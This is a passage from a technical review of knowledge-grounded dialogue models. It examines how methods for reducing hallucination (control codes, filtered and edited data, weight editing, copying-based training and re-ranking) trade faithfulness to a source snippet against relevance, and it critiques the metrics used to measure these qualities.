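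The resulting dataset, WOW++, averages eight suitable snippets per turn. Only 41 turns have exactly one, and 39 have none. The wizard's own choice was among the snippets on display in 697 conversations. In 160 of these (23 percent), it did not meet the threshold, and in 136 of the 160, the annotators found at least one other snippet suitable.

In one such case, a person says they have had their heart broken a few times and asks, "how about you?" The wizard's snippet describes a television episode in which a married couple revive their alter egos on the day before Valentine's Day. A reply that keeps to this snippet will hardly answer the person. One of the alternative snippets says people believe the pain of a broken heart is part of the survival instinct, which would at least allow a sympathetic reply about heartbreak.

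With the television snippet, even the best trade-offs between faithfulness and relevance are poor. Generating and comparing more replies will not produce one that draws its content from the episode and responds well to the heartbreak. With the other snippet, the same model might find a reply that is both faithful and relevant. Some of the loss of relevance that researchers attribute to pursuing faithfulness may therefore come from using the wrong snippet.

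However, Eric and colleagues' own test suggests that better snippets improve informativeness more than appropriateness. They had GPT-2 write replies for 100 conversations, once with the wizard's snippet and once with the one that most annotators had chosen. Two experts rated the replies from 0 to 2. On topics absent from the training data, the better snippet raised informativeness from 1.00 to 1.25, but appropriateness only from 1.33 to 1.34. On familiar topics, informativeness rose from 1.18 to 1.29 and appropriateness from 1.60 to 1.70. GPT-2 was not pushed to keep to the snippet, so it could ignore an unsuitable one and still write a fitting reply. A system pushed to be faithful is less free to do that, so better snippets would probably help it more.

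Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation* that mismatched or redundant knowledge also leads a model to make false statements. They therefore strengthen the influence of the conversation history. Their system runs the model a second time with the snippet and the last message but almost none of the earlier conversation. It then subtracts a share of the resulting token probabilities from the ordinary ones, which is the opposite of giving PMI more weight. They define hallucination as a conflict with the facts, so a reply could improve by their standard while moving away from the snippet.

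For some messages, no encyclopaedia sentence would be enough. In a sample of the WOW++ conversations, 10 percent of the last messages were personal questions, such as whether the other speaker plays football, and 57 percent were general statements that left the next turn open. Dziri and colleagues asked a linguist to examine 400 wizard replies from 45 *FaithDial* conversations, and 48 percent of the conversations contained something the wizard could not answer from the snippet. Half of these cases were factual questions about the topic, 30 percent were personal questions and 20 percent involved opinions. In the corrected replies, the wizard admits ignorance and then offers the snippet's fact, as in the surfing example, so the person still doesn't get an answer.

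### What supported replies look like

Even with a suitable snippet, a model has to learn from examples how to use it in conversation, and Wizard of Wikipedia has few good examples. Rashkin and colleagues found that 44 percent of its training replies contained a first-person singular pronoun, and their classifier accepted 23 percent of the replies as entailed by the snippet.

Two studies by Dziri and colleagues show that a reply's style is closely related to whether the knowledge supports it. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, personal disclosures such as opinions, feelings and experiences accounted for 50.9 percent of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia. In the audit for *FaithDial*, 98.9 percent of the faithful replies in the original data conveyed objective information. About a quarter of the faithful replies in the linguists' sample also did not fit the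 conversation. A model trained to imitate the supported replies will therefore learn to state facts, but will have few examples of someone acknowledging a remark or asking a question while staying within the snippet.

### The control-code experiment

Rashkin and colleagues wanted supported replies from this mixed data without throwing most of it away. For every gold reply in the training set, they recorded whether it used the first person, whether its lexical precision was in the top, middle or bottom third, and whether the entailment classifier accepted it. They turned each result into a control code and put the three codes c in front of the model's input. Training then minimised the usual loss, with the codes as an extra condition:

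loss = −(1 / |y|) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, k, c)

During training, the codes described the reply the model was about to see. When the model wrote its own replies, the system always supplied the codes for no first person, high precision and entailment. The model could therefore learn fluent conversation from all 73,571 examples while producing only one kind of reply.

Tests with single codes confirm that the properties tend to occur together. Without codes, 49.8 percent of T5's replies avoided the first person and 44.4 percent passed the entailment classifier. Using only the code for no first person raised the share that passed the classifier to 65.1 percent, and using only the entailment code raised the share that avoided the first person to 80.3 percent. With all three codes, 99.9 percent avoided the first person and 89.4 percent passed the classifier.

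Simply filtering the training data had much the same effect. When Rashkin and colleagues trained T5 only on the roughly 12,000 replies that met all three conditions, 99.6 percent of its replies on familiar topics avoided the first person and 91.9 percent passed the classifier. The change in style therefore comes from selecting supported replies, whatever the method.

On the human raters' five-point scale, the codes raised T5's faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and its objectivity (whether a reply contains only factual information) from 2.82 to 4.53. Relevance fell from 4.84 to 4.66, a statistically significant difference, while fluency stayed at 5.00. Adding resampling brought relevance back to 4.82 but lowered faithfulness.

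In one of the paper's examples, a person says they had a tough time growing up as a redhead, but that things are getting better. The snippet gives the frequency of red hair. Plain T5 replied that it loves red hair and then garbled the statistic. With all the codes, T5 replied "red hair occurs naturally in 1-2% of the human population", which is correct but ignores what the person confided.

In another example, the codes improved both faithfulness and relevance. A person asks whether curry is a spice, a dish or both, and the snippet defines it as an umbrella term for a number of dishes. Plain T5 began with "it's a spice!" before giving the definition. With the codes, it gave only the definition, which is better supported and also answers the question. Whether faithfulness reduces relevance depends partly on what the person wants, because leaving out the chat may not hurt the answer to a factual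 question but removes the main part of a reply to someone who shares a feeling.

### The size of the loss

The 0.18-point loss in relevance is much smaller than the 0.98-point gain on the same scale, but plain T5 was already close to the maximum for relevance, so the loss roughly doubled the average distance from a perfect 5, from 0.16 to 0.34. The average also doesn't show how the loss was distributed. Over 100 replies, 18 could have been one point worse, or six could have been three points worse. Six replies that ignored the person would matter more to users than 18 that were slightly stiff.

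Chawla and colleagues later ran their own human comparison of T5 with and without control codes. Three annotators scored each of 100 examples from 1 to 5 for relevance and answered yes or no on faithfulness. The researchers then rescaled the relevance scores to run from 0 to 1. The table shows averages with standard errors.

| System | Relevance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.761 ± 0.017 | 0.880 ± 0.022 |
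| T5 with control codes | 0.718 ± 0.017 | 0.907 ± 0.019 |

The codes lowered relevance by 0.043, which is about 0.17 points on the original five-point scale and almost the same as the 0.18 in the earlier study. If we treat the two averages as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.017² + 0.017²), or 0.024. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.090 to a gain of 0.004, which just includes zero. Faithfulness rose by 0.027 with a standard error of 0.029, and the interval runs from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.084. The same annotator rated all the systems' replies to a given conversation, so a paired analysis might narrow both intervals. On these figures alone, the loss of relevance is better supported than the gain in faithfulness.

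The two studies thus agree that the codes reduce relevance, but not on how much they improve faithfulness. A likely reason is that Chawla and colleagues told annotators to judge support only for claims about the outside world, so opinions and remarks like "I want to see that movie" did not count against a reply. In the earlier study, every part of a reply needed support, so removing personal remarks could raise the score. Chawla and colleagues also used beam search, which they found gave better faithfulness than the nucleus sampling used in the earlier study, so plain T5 may have had less room to improve. If a little invented small talk is acceptable, the codes seem to improve faithfulness too little to justify the loss of relevance.

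The linguists' study suggests a much larger loss of relevance. Dziri and colleagues classified 200 replies from each of several models, including GPT-2 with control codes. The codes cut the share of wholly or partly hallucinated replies from 81.2 to 36.0 percent. But 42.0 percent of the replies with codes were faithful without fitting the conversation, and most of these copied large parts of the snippet. The share of faithful replies that did not fit was 3.6 percent for plain GPT-2 and 8.5 percent for the human wizards.

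These figures exaggerate the contrast, because the linguists judged whether a reply fit the conversation only when it was faithful. They didn't count how many of plain GPT-2's hallucinated replies also ignored the person. The share of replies that were both faithful and fitting rose from 11.7 to 19.5 percent with the codes, so a user who insists on both would be better off with them, even though the typical faithful reply became less cooperative.

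Still, it is hard to reconcile 42 percent of replies failing to fit with an average relevance of 4.66 out of 5. The difference between GPT-2 and T5 is probably not the main explanation, since T5 with control codes also did badly on cooperativeness in *FaithDial*. The wording of the rating question may matter more. A rater asked whether something is a "natural reply" may accept a fact on the right topic, while a linguist looking for cooperation will notice that it doesn't answer what the other speaker asked. The original code was also not public, so Dziri and colleagues had to build their own version, which may have behaved differently.

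### Changing the data

If models lose relevance because their supported examples are dry, rewriting those examples should help. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* had already shown that the data could not be the only source of unfaithful replies, because plain GPT-2 hallucinated in a larger share of its replies than the human wizards did. The paper suggests several causes in the models, including sampling and patterns learned in pre-training, but does not test them separately.

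*FaithDial* tested the effect of the data more directly. Annotators edited 84.7 percent of the wizards' replies in 5,649 conversations, with instructions to make them faithful and cooperative. Three new workers checked 500 edited replies and found 94.4 percent faithful. The edited replies have a wider range of styles than the faithful originals. Among the faithful edited replies, 18.3 percent acknowledge what the person said, and 36.2 percent express an opinion that the snippet supports.

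Dziri and colleagues then trained T5 on the original and the edited data, with and without control codes. Three raters judged each of 200 replies per system, all to conversations from the *FaithDial* test set. If a reply was faithful, they also rated it from 1 to 4 for cooperativeness (whether it is coherent with the previous turn and helpful) and engagement (whether it moves the conversation forward).

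| Training data | System | Hallucinated replies | Cooperativeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 with control codes | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| *FaithDial* | T5 | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| *FaithDial* | T5 with control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |

Plain T5 trained on *FaithDial* hallucinated less than half as often as T5 trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia data, and its faithful replies were more cooperative and engaging. It also did better on all three measures than T5 trained on the original data with control codes. Much of the apparent trade-off in Wizard of Wikipedia therefore comes from its training examples.

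But even with clean data, the codes reduced hallucination by only 2.4 percentage points and lowered cooperativeness by more than a full point. A training method that taught T5 to distinguish faithful replies from hallucinated ones, without rewarding overlap with the snippet, did better. With this method, T5 hallucinated in 19.9 percent of its replies and had the highest cooperativeness (3.79) and engagement (2.60) in the study. The contrast suggests that relevance suffers mainly when a system is made faithful by increasing its word overlap with the snippet.

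The ratings have weaknesses. Raters scored cooperativeness only for faithful replies, so the averages for different systems cover different kinds of replies. They also scored abstractiveness from 1 to 4, but one reported average is 0.92, which is below the minimum. The test conversations came from the edited dataset, which favours models trained on it. However, on original Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, training T5 on *FaithDial* also cut hallucination from 48.0 to 24.2 percent and raised cooperativeness from 2.96 to 3.54.

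The trade-off returned when Dziri and colleagues tested T5 on other kinds of conversation. On TopicalChat, whose snippets include news articles and Reddit posts, T5 trained on *FaithDial* hallucinated in 41.0 percent of its replies, against 71.4 percent for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself, but it scored lower on cooperativeness, at 3.07 against 3.53. On CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films, hallucination was 48.4 against 68.4 percent and cooperativeness 3.29 against 3.43. In each case the comparison model was trained on the same kind of conversation used in the test, so some of the loss in cooperativeness may be due to unfamiliar material rather than to faithfulness. Even so, training on good examples from one kind of conversation did not make T5 both faithful and cooperative in these others.

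## How copied replies arise

Knowledge-grounded models often copy their source text, even when nobody has tried to make them more faithful. Wilie and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wizard of Wikipedia in the usual way, and with ordinary beam search, 24.3 percent of its replies on familiar topics were direct copies of the knowledge snippet. Both the training data and beam search contribute to this copying, and many methods for raising faithfulness increase it.

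### Training and search

Training rewards a model for giving high probability to each word of the gold reply, and some words are much easier to predict than others. If the wizard reused a name, date or phrase from the snippet, the model can find it in its input. The rest of the reply depends on the wizard's tastes and memories, so many continuations are about equally plausible. A model trained on such replies should therefore give copied words high probabilities and spread the remaining probability thinly over everything else.

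Rashkin and colleagues' figures fit this account. Without control codes, 56 percent of the words in GPT-2's replies and 64 percent of those in T5's also appeared in the snippet, compared with 43 percent in the wizards' training replies. Decoding may explain part of the difference, because the researchers used nucleus sampling, which excluded many of the less probable words.

Searching for the most probable reply makes the imbalance worse. Suppose the snippet's first word has probability 0.1 as the start of the reply, and each later word of the snippet has probability 0.95 once copying has begun. A 20-word copy then has probability 0.1 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.04. A ten-word reply in the model's own words might start with a word of probability 0.3 and continue with words of probability 0.5, for a total probability of 0.3 × 0.5⁹, or about 0.0006. Greedy decoding picks the second reply because its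 first word is more probable, and sampling starts the copy only one time in ten. Beam search can keep both openings, and after two more words the copy is more probable.

Wilie and colleagues' results for ordinary decoding follow this pattern. The table shows average KF1 on familiar topics, in percent and without any re-ranking.

| Decoding | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling (3 tokens) | 39.7 | 49.3 |
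| Nucleus sampling (threshold 0.5) | 46.2 | 55.3 |
| Greedy | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 64.5 | 77.8 |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 68.9 | 81.8 |

KF1 rises most, by 16 points for GPT-2 and 22 for T5, when a beam of 5 replaces greedy decoding. With 10 beams, 24.3 percent of GPT-2's replies are direct copies of the snippet (15.3 percent on unfamiliar topics), but these don't account for the whole increase. Even if every direct copy had a KF1 of 100, the other replies would have to average about 59, well above the greedy average, to produce the overall 68.9. Beam search therefore makes GPT-2 borrow more from the snippet even when it doesn't copy it outright.

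Beam search also increases overlap with the gold reply. GPT-2's BLEU-4 rose from 12.4 with greedy decoding to 15.4 with 10 beams, so a developer who chooses the decoding method by BLEU will tend to pick one that copies more.

KnowledGPT, a system that finds its own snippet, is the one exception in the same paper. Its KF1 fell from 56.4 percent with greedy decoding to 47.3 percent with 10 beams, and its BLEU-4 fell from 5.8 to 2.5. Wilie and colleagues saw the same drop in repeated trials but did not determine the cause.

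### Controls, rewards and instructions

Control codes based on word overlap are almost direct instructions to copy. In Rashkin and colleagues' tests with single codes, the code for high lexical precision raised the share of T5's words that came from the snippet from 63.9 to 76.1 percent. Surprisingly, the entailment code alone raised it to 77.7 percent, apparently because the replies the classifier accepts in this dataset also stay close to the snippet's wording. With all three codes, the share reached 84.2 percent.

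Rewards can increase copying further because they let a model learn from its own copied replies. Quark, a training method designed to remove unwanted behaviour, repeatedly samples texts from the model, scores them and labels each one with a token for its score. The model trains on the labelled texts and is then always given the token for the best score when it is used. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (Daheim, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) adapted Quark to dialogue, with entailment and word overlap as the scores, and applied it to Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions.

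The share of replies that FaithCritic flagged as hallucinated fell from 24.3 percent for plain Flan-T5 to 10.3 percent with control codes and 7.9 percent with Quark. Density, which gives extra weight to long copied passages, rose from 12.4 to 13.9 with control codes and 18.6 with Quark. If the best-scoring samples are near-copies, each round of Quark training makes near-copies more likely in the next round.

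A strict instruction to use only the supplied document probably has a similar effect, since repeating the document's words is the safest way to obey. Training a model to trust the document can also increase copying, even if the training doesn't explicitly reward it. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this for Context-DPO, which trains models to follow a supplied text when it conflicts with what they have learned. With Llama 3, the median density of Context-DPO's answers was 4.2, compared with 2.7 for a method that only changes the prompt.

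### The Chanel perfume example

A copied sentence can contain the answer and still be a bad reply. In one of Rashkin and colleagues' examples, two people discuss the perfume Chanel No. 5. One says a chemist called Ernest Beaux developed it, and the other asks when. According to the snippet, Chanel felt that the time was right for a scent that would epitomise the flapper and speak to "the liberated spirit of the 1920s".

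Plain T5 replied, "he was making it in the 1920s." T5 with control codes repeated the entire snippet. The copy is 27 words long, and only the last two help with the question. It doesn't mention Beaux, and the person has to work out that the decade at the end is the answer. Yet its KF1 is 1, the maximum, while plain T5's direct answer scores 0.15.

The direct answer is slightly risky. The snippet doesn't include the date Beaux made the perfume, so T5's answer relies on an inference from the description of the launch. A strict rater could mark the answer down for that, but would have no grounds to call a copy of the snippet unsupported.

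In another example, the snippet had no answer to copy. A person asked which countries have a version of the television series *Dancing with the Stars*, and the snippet said only that there are several international versions based on a British programme. The dialogue system dodecaDialogue recited the snippet, which left the question unanswered but didn't mislead anyone. T5 with control codes answered "british, uk, england, and japan", but nothing in the snippet supports Japan.

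### The case for copying

Long and colleagues argue that models should copy more. They focus on question answering from retrieved documents, especially in medicine, where a patient reading about a rare disease may not notice a mistake. Rewording a passage can change its meaning, and the reader then needs a citation to check the result. A copied sentence keeps the original wording, so the reader can look for it in the source.

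Long and colleagues first looked for a link between copying and hallucination in RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators have marked the hallucinated words. They used 839 questions, each with answers from six models. The models that copied more, by both coverage and density, had fewer hallucinated words. But there were only six models, and they differ in many ways besides copying, so the comparison can't show that copying reduced hallucination.

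The method has two stages. The first uses prompts to produce answers that copy heavily. One prompt tells a model to select the relevant sentences and order them, and another also lets it write short links between them. In a third approach, a writer drafts an answer and a reviewer comments on its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, for up to five rounds.

With Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, ordering whole sentences gave the best average faithfulness score, at 91.4 out of 100. The loop scored 88.7 and an ordinary prompt 70.7. The loop's answers were more fluent than the ordered sentences and closer to the question by embedding similarity, so relaxing the demand for exact copying cost little faithfulness. (These scores come from automatic checkers, which may themselves favour copied text.)

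The second stage uses such answers to train a model called CopyPasteLLM. For each question, the researchers generate three ordinary answers and three that copy. They filter out weak answers, and a language model compares the rest to find the one with the least serious hallucinations. Where they know the correct conclusion, they add it to the best copying answer and add wrong conclusions to the other copying answers. They then train the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred texts more probable relative to rejected ones.

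The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions with passages that contradict established facts. The correct answer is the one the passage supports, so the benchmark measures faithfulness rather than truth. After training on 365 questions, Llama 3 answered correctly 92.8 percent of the time. The best competing method, Context-DPO, reached 80.2 percent after training on 18,000 examples. With two other underlying models, the leads over the best competitor were 12.2 and 24.5 points.

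Some of this lead may come from the choice of training questions. CopyPasteLLM trained on 365 questions, 241 of them from FaithEval, and the researchers tested on FaithEval's remaining 759. Context-DPO had trained on another benchmark, ConFiQA, where it beat CopyPasteLLM in five of six comparisons. CopyPasteLLM came close in several of these with far less data, but its advantage is smaller than the FaithEval scores alone suggest.

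It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from copying. When Long and colleagues left the answers that copied text out of the training data, accuracy on ConFiQA fell. When they kept those answers but didn't add the correct and incorrect conclusions, accuracy often fell almost to the level of the untrained model. Much of the gain therefore depends on teaching the model which conclusion to draw, which a copied passage doesn't provide.

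More copying is not always better. CoCoLex, a decoding method that favours words from the source, had a median density of 50.1, against 10.5 for CopyPasteLLM. But it chose the right answer on FaithEval only 69.2 percent of the time. Long and colleagues suspect "blind copying", in which the method reproduces the text without selecting what matters.

Copying also helps less when no single passage settles the question. On biomedical questions where experts readily agreed on the answer, CopyPasteLLM raised Llama 3's accuracy from 75.5 to 86.9 percent. Where the experts initially disagreed, it raised Llama 3's accuracy only from 48.9 to 51.3 percent and slightly lowered Llama 3.1's.

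### The case against copying

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions says little about whether people find copied answers useful. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, studied this with 480 questions and 31 trained crowdworkers. They compared five kinds of answer that use sources with increasing freedom:

- Extractive answers list passages from the sources.
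- Quoted answers join short quotations with as few other words as possible.
- Paraphrased answers restate the quotations without adding or removing information.
- Entailed answers can also leave things out and draw conclusions, provided the sources support them.
- Abstractive answers can add claims from elsewhere.

GPT-4 wrote the last four kinds. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini and a system in which GPT-4 answered and another program then looked for citations. Workers rated each answer's usefulness from 1 to 3 and checked whether its citations supported it. Citation coverage is the share of sentences whose cited sources support every claim (it is unrelated to coverage as a measure of copying).

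Perceived usefulness was over 200 percent higher for answers with citations added afterwards than for extractive answers, but citation coverage was over 50 percent lower, at 43.4 percent of sentences. The usefulness figure can't be a simple comparison of average ratings, because a rise from the lowest possible rating to the highest would be exactly 200 percent. Worledge and colleagues may have rescaled the ratings first. The size of the increase is therefore hard to interpret, though its direction is clear.

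Copied answers were also much easier to check. Sentences that paraphrased a quotation took over 40 percent longer to verify than quoted sentences, and sentences with citations added afterwards took about three times as long.

Entailed answers, which fall between the two extremes, were about as useful and fluent as Gemini's, but Gemini's citation coverage was over 80 percent lower, at 15.0 percent of sentences. Gemini's answers could therefore have had much higher coverage with similar usefulness and fluency. Coverage fell sharply only when systems could add claims that the cited sources did not contain. A system can gain much of the usefulness of free writing and keep most of its support if it restates the sources and adds nothing.

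Worledge and colleagues also looked at why quoted answers received low ratings. Many were too long, including 80 percent of the poorly rated answers to medical questions. Quoted answers averaged 57 words, compared with 33 for entailed answers. For questions that required combining several facts, 52.5 percent of the poorly rated answers gave the facts without the conclusion. In one example, the question is whether the directors of two films come from the same country. The quoted answer contains four quotations about the films and directors, while the entailed answer begins with "No". For questions that called for an explanation suitable for a third-grader, 71.8 percent of the poorly rated answers had an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral" and "synodical".

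Paraphrasing alone fixes the style but doesn't shorten the answer or supply a conclusion. Paraphrased answers averaged 60 words, slightly more than quoted ones. The Chanel reply has the same problem, because no rewording that keeps all of the snippet's information will answer the question in a few words.

The best form therefore depends on the use. The table follows Worledge and colleagues' recommendations.

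| Situation | Best form | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are costly and the sources are already readable | Extractive or quoted | Helping lawyers find documents, or doctors read case histories |
| Errors are costly and the information needs rewriting | Paraphrased or entailed | Explaining medical records to patients |
| Errors matter little and new ideas are welcome | Abstractive | Brainstorming, slogans, dialogue for games |

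Knowledge-grounded dialogue is usually closest to the second row, since a reply has to fit what someone has just said and be supported by the text. Copying's main advantage, that the reply is easy to check against the text, is also smaller in dialogue. In the Wizard of Wikipedia setting, the apprentice can't see the snippet, so an exact copy is no easier to check than a paraphrase.

### Elastic Weight Removal

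If conversation needs faithful replies in new words, can training produce them? Daheim and colleagues developed Elastic Weight Removal to reduce hallucination by editing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They later extended it to reduce copying too.

The method starts with a dialogue model trained in the usual way, with weights θ₀. The researchers train a copy of it further on hallucinated replies, which makes it worse on purpose. The difference between this "anti-expert" and the original, τ₁, shows how the weights change when the model learns to hallucinate. They train a second copy on abstractive replies to get a similar difference, τ₂. The final model subtracts the first difference and adds the second:

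θ′ = (λ₀f₀θ₀ − λ₁f₁τ₁ + λ₂f₂τ₂) / (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂)

The researchers choose the numbers λ to control how strongly each part counts. The values f measure each weight's importance by estimating its Fisher information as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the training replies. A weight's f is large when a small change to that weight would greatly change the model's predictions. An older method, task arithmetic, leaves out f and subtracts the same multiple of τ₁ for every weight.

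For example, suppose a weight is 2.0 in the dialogue model and 2.5 in the anti-expert, with λ₀ = 1, λ₁ = 0.1 and no abstractive expert. If the weight is equally important for ordinary and hallucinated replies, the formula lowers it to 1.77. If it is a hundred times less important for hallucinated replies, it stays very close to 2.0. The method therefore mainly changes the weights most involved in hallucination.

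For the anti-expert, Daheim and colleagues used Wizard of Wikipedia replies that the *FaithDial* annotators had marked as hallucinated. For the abstractive expert, they used the high-coverage replies from the lowest-density third. These replies use many of the snippet's words but few long stretches of it, so they are less likely to be copied or made up.

Subtracting the anti-expert alone reduced hallucination but increased copying. The share of replies that FaithCritic flagged fell from 24.3 to 18.1 percent, while density rose from 12.4 to 13.5. When the researchers added the abstractive expert and varied its strength, they found a range of settings that produced less hallucination and less copying than plain Flan-T5.

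Three experts in language processing then rated 218 replies from each of several systems. They judged whether the snippet supported the whole reply, rated cooperativeness from 1 to 3, and marked each reply as a real paraphrase or substantial copying. The last column gives the share of judgements that marked a reply as a paraphrase, calculated from the reported averages.

| System | Supported | Cooperativeness | Paraphrased |
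|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 72.3% | 1.74 | 19% |
| Elastic Weight Removal with abstractive expert | 75.1% | 1.62 | 25% |
| Control codes | 85.5% | 1.58 | 12% |
| Control codes and task arithmetic | 88.8% | 1.58 | 16% |
| Quark | 93.1% | 1.51 | 5% |
| Control codes and Elastic Weight Removal | 96.8% | 1.50 | 8% |

The most faithful systems copied the most and were the least cooperative, but some changes improved both faithfulness and paraphrasing. The abstractive expert improved both compared with plain Flan-T5, although the gain in faithfulness was not statistically significant and cooperativeness fell. Adding task arithmetic to control codes also improved both and left cooperativeness unchanged. Control codes with Elastic Weight Removal produced more supported replies than Quark and slightly more paraphrases.

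On the automatic scores, CaPE is a stronger counterexample. This method, first developed for summarisation, subtracts the parameters of a hallucination anti-expert and adds those of an expert trained on faithful replies, weighting every parameter equally. It reduced the share of replies that FaithCritic flagged from 24.3 to 13.2 percent and lowered density, a measure of copying, from 12.4 to 11.2. The same happened in a model three times the size. The human raters didn't assess CaPE, so these results depend on FaithCritic, but they suggest that a model can become more faithful while copying less.

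The abstractive expert worked less well on DSTC9, a set of customer-service conversations. It raised the share of supported replies from 89.7 to 94.7 percent, but paraphrasing fell from 71 to 49 percent and cooperativeness from 2.83 to 2.41. Daheim and colleagues suspect that the way they chose the training examples caused this. Replies in this dataset contain long follow-up questions, which lower density even if the rest of the reply is a copy, so some of the examples chosen as abstractive may have taught the model to copy.

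Even on Wizard of Wikipedia, raters judged only a quarter of the replies from the system with the abstractive expert to be real paraphrases. All of the systems used beam search with 10 beams, the setting that gave the highest KF1 in Wilie and colleagues' tests of ordinary decoding. Some of the remaining copying may therefore come from beam search, which changing the weights does not alter.

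## Re-ranking complete replies for both qualities

A beam search with 10 beams can produce 10 complete replies, but a system normally returns only the most probable one. Wilie and colleagues examined the others and found some that were more faithful than the returned reply and at least as relevant. They built PICK to find such replies, and their results are the main source of the claim that re-ranking avoids the trade-off. PICK scores the candidates with existing metrics, so it needs no further training or new labelled data.

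### How PICK chooses a reply

The underlying model is GPT-2 or T5, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia in the usual way. PICK works in four steps:

1. It generates r candidate replies, either by keeping the best r beams or by drawing r samples. In most of the tests, r is 10.
2. It removes candidates with repetitive words or with any word longer than 30 characters, which are signs of broken text.
3. It gives each remaining candidate a KF1 score, for word overlap with the snippet, and a FED score, for how DialoGPT expects a person to react.
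4. It adds the two scores and returns the candidate with the highest total.

If C is the set of candidates that pass the filter, the chosen reply is

ŷ = argmax over y in C of [KF1(y, k) + FED(x, y)]

In Wilie and colleagues' example of a conversation about Axl Rose's tantrums, GPT-2's most probable reply repeated the person's remark and shared no words with the snippet, so its KF1 was 0. PICK chose a reply with a KF1 of 0.58, which said that various media outlets have named Rose one of the greatest singers of all time. The snippet supports this reply, which adds something to the conversation but ignores the tantrums.

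In a conversation about Harry Potter, a person recalls how popular the series was when they were young. The ordinary reply expresses amazement at the sales but gives no figure. PICK selects a reply that begins "I agree" and then gives the snippet's figures of 500 million copies and 73 languages. This reply is more faithful to the snippet and more relevant to the conversation.

In the last example, PICK only replaces one hallucination with another. Someone says they like Elvis Presley's version of "My Way", and the snippet describes how his career began in 1954 with the producer Sam Phillips, who wanted to bring African American music to a wider audience. The ordinary reply contains a made-up first album in the early 1960s. In the reply PICK chose, Presley himself "was a producer" and had Phillips's ambition. That reply has a KF1 of 0.73, against 0.20 for the ordinary one, and Wilie and colleagues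 present it as an example of greater faithfulness despite this error.

### What the FED score measures

Wilie and colleagues sorted FED's 18 qualities into groups and kept only the one they call turn-level basic, which covers whether a reply is semantically appropriate, understandable and fluent. FED's relevance score is in a group they left out.

The basic FED scores may not depend on the conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), who designed FED in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, used the whole conversation to score relevance and correctness, but scored most other qualities of a single turn from the reply alone. Wilie and colleagues may have changed this, since they define their relevance score as a function of both the history and the reply. If they kept the original procedure, a candidate reply would get the same FED score whatever the person had just asked.

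The basic scores also correlate only weakly with human judgement. With the version of DialoGPT that worked best overall, Mehri and Eskenazi found correlations of 0.155 for semantic appropriateness, 0.111 for understandability and 0.224 for fluency. (The correlation for relevance was 0.152.) Combining the three basic scores adds less information than it might seem to, because they all use the same approving remarks, as Kawamoto, Okano and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Follow-up Study on Evaluation Metrics Using Follow-up Utterances*. Approving remarks also seem to be less informative than complaining ones. De Bruyn, Lotfi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Domain Dialog Evaluation using Follow-Ups Likelihood*, tested FED's remarks with another language model and found an average correlation with human ratings of 0.24 for approving remarks and 0.39 for complaining ones.

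De Bruyn and colleagues also note that FED computes the likelihood of the history, reply and follow-up remark together, which favours longer conversations. Candidates for the same turn share a history but differ in length, so a similar bias could affect the choice between them.

Other tests of FED gave mixed results. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared its overall score with human ratings on several datasets. On 300 replies from TopicalChat, which is also knowledge-grounded, the correlation was −0.124, so people slightly preferred the replies that FED scored lower. On replies in everyday conversations, which people rated only for coherence with the context, the correlation was 0.485. However, those replies came from an older, simpler kind of model, whose worst replies are probably easy to spot. Both results are for the overall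 score, not for the three basic scores on their own.

Wilie and colleagues chose this combination by testing pairs of metrics as selectors. They judged each pair by the sum of four normalised results: BLEU-4, F1 and ROUGE-L against the gold reply, and KF1 against the snippet. (ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.) KF1 has an advantage as a selector because it is also one of the four criteria. None of the four measures relevance directly. USL-H, one of the rejected alternatives to FED, had a correlation of 0.322 with human ratings in Yeh and colleagues' test on TopicalChat.

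### Adding two different scales

KF1 lies between 0 and 1, while FED is a difference between log-likelihoods and has no fixed limits. Wilie and colleagues add the two because they consider both qualities equally important, and they describe no rescaling. But a plain sum does not give two scores equal influence. PICK prefers reply A to reply B when

KF1(A) − KF1(B) > FED(B) − FED(A)

so whichever score varies more among the candidates has more say in the choice.

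Suppose a near-copy has a KF1 of 0.9 and a FED score of 0.2, while a freer reply scores 0.5 on both. The near-copy has the higher sum, 1.1 to 1.0. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies every FED score by 1.44, so for the same two replies, the freer one now has the higher sum, 1.22 to 1.19.

The usual remedy is to put the scores on a common scale before adding them. *GDPO* (2026) makes this change in a training method that uses several rewards, because normalising only their sum can erase the difference between distinct combinations of rewards. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the options for choosing among finished samples:

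| Method | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Multiplies each score by a fixed weight | The weights need tuning and may not suit every input |
| Ranks | Replaces each score by its rank among the candidates | Ignores how large the differences are |
| Min–max | Stretches each score so that the candidates run from 0 to 1 | One outlier can compress all the other differences |
| Z-score | Subtracts an average and divides by the standard deviation, usually from earlier data | The earlier data may not resemble the new inputs |

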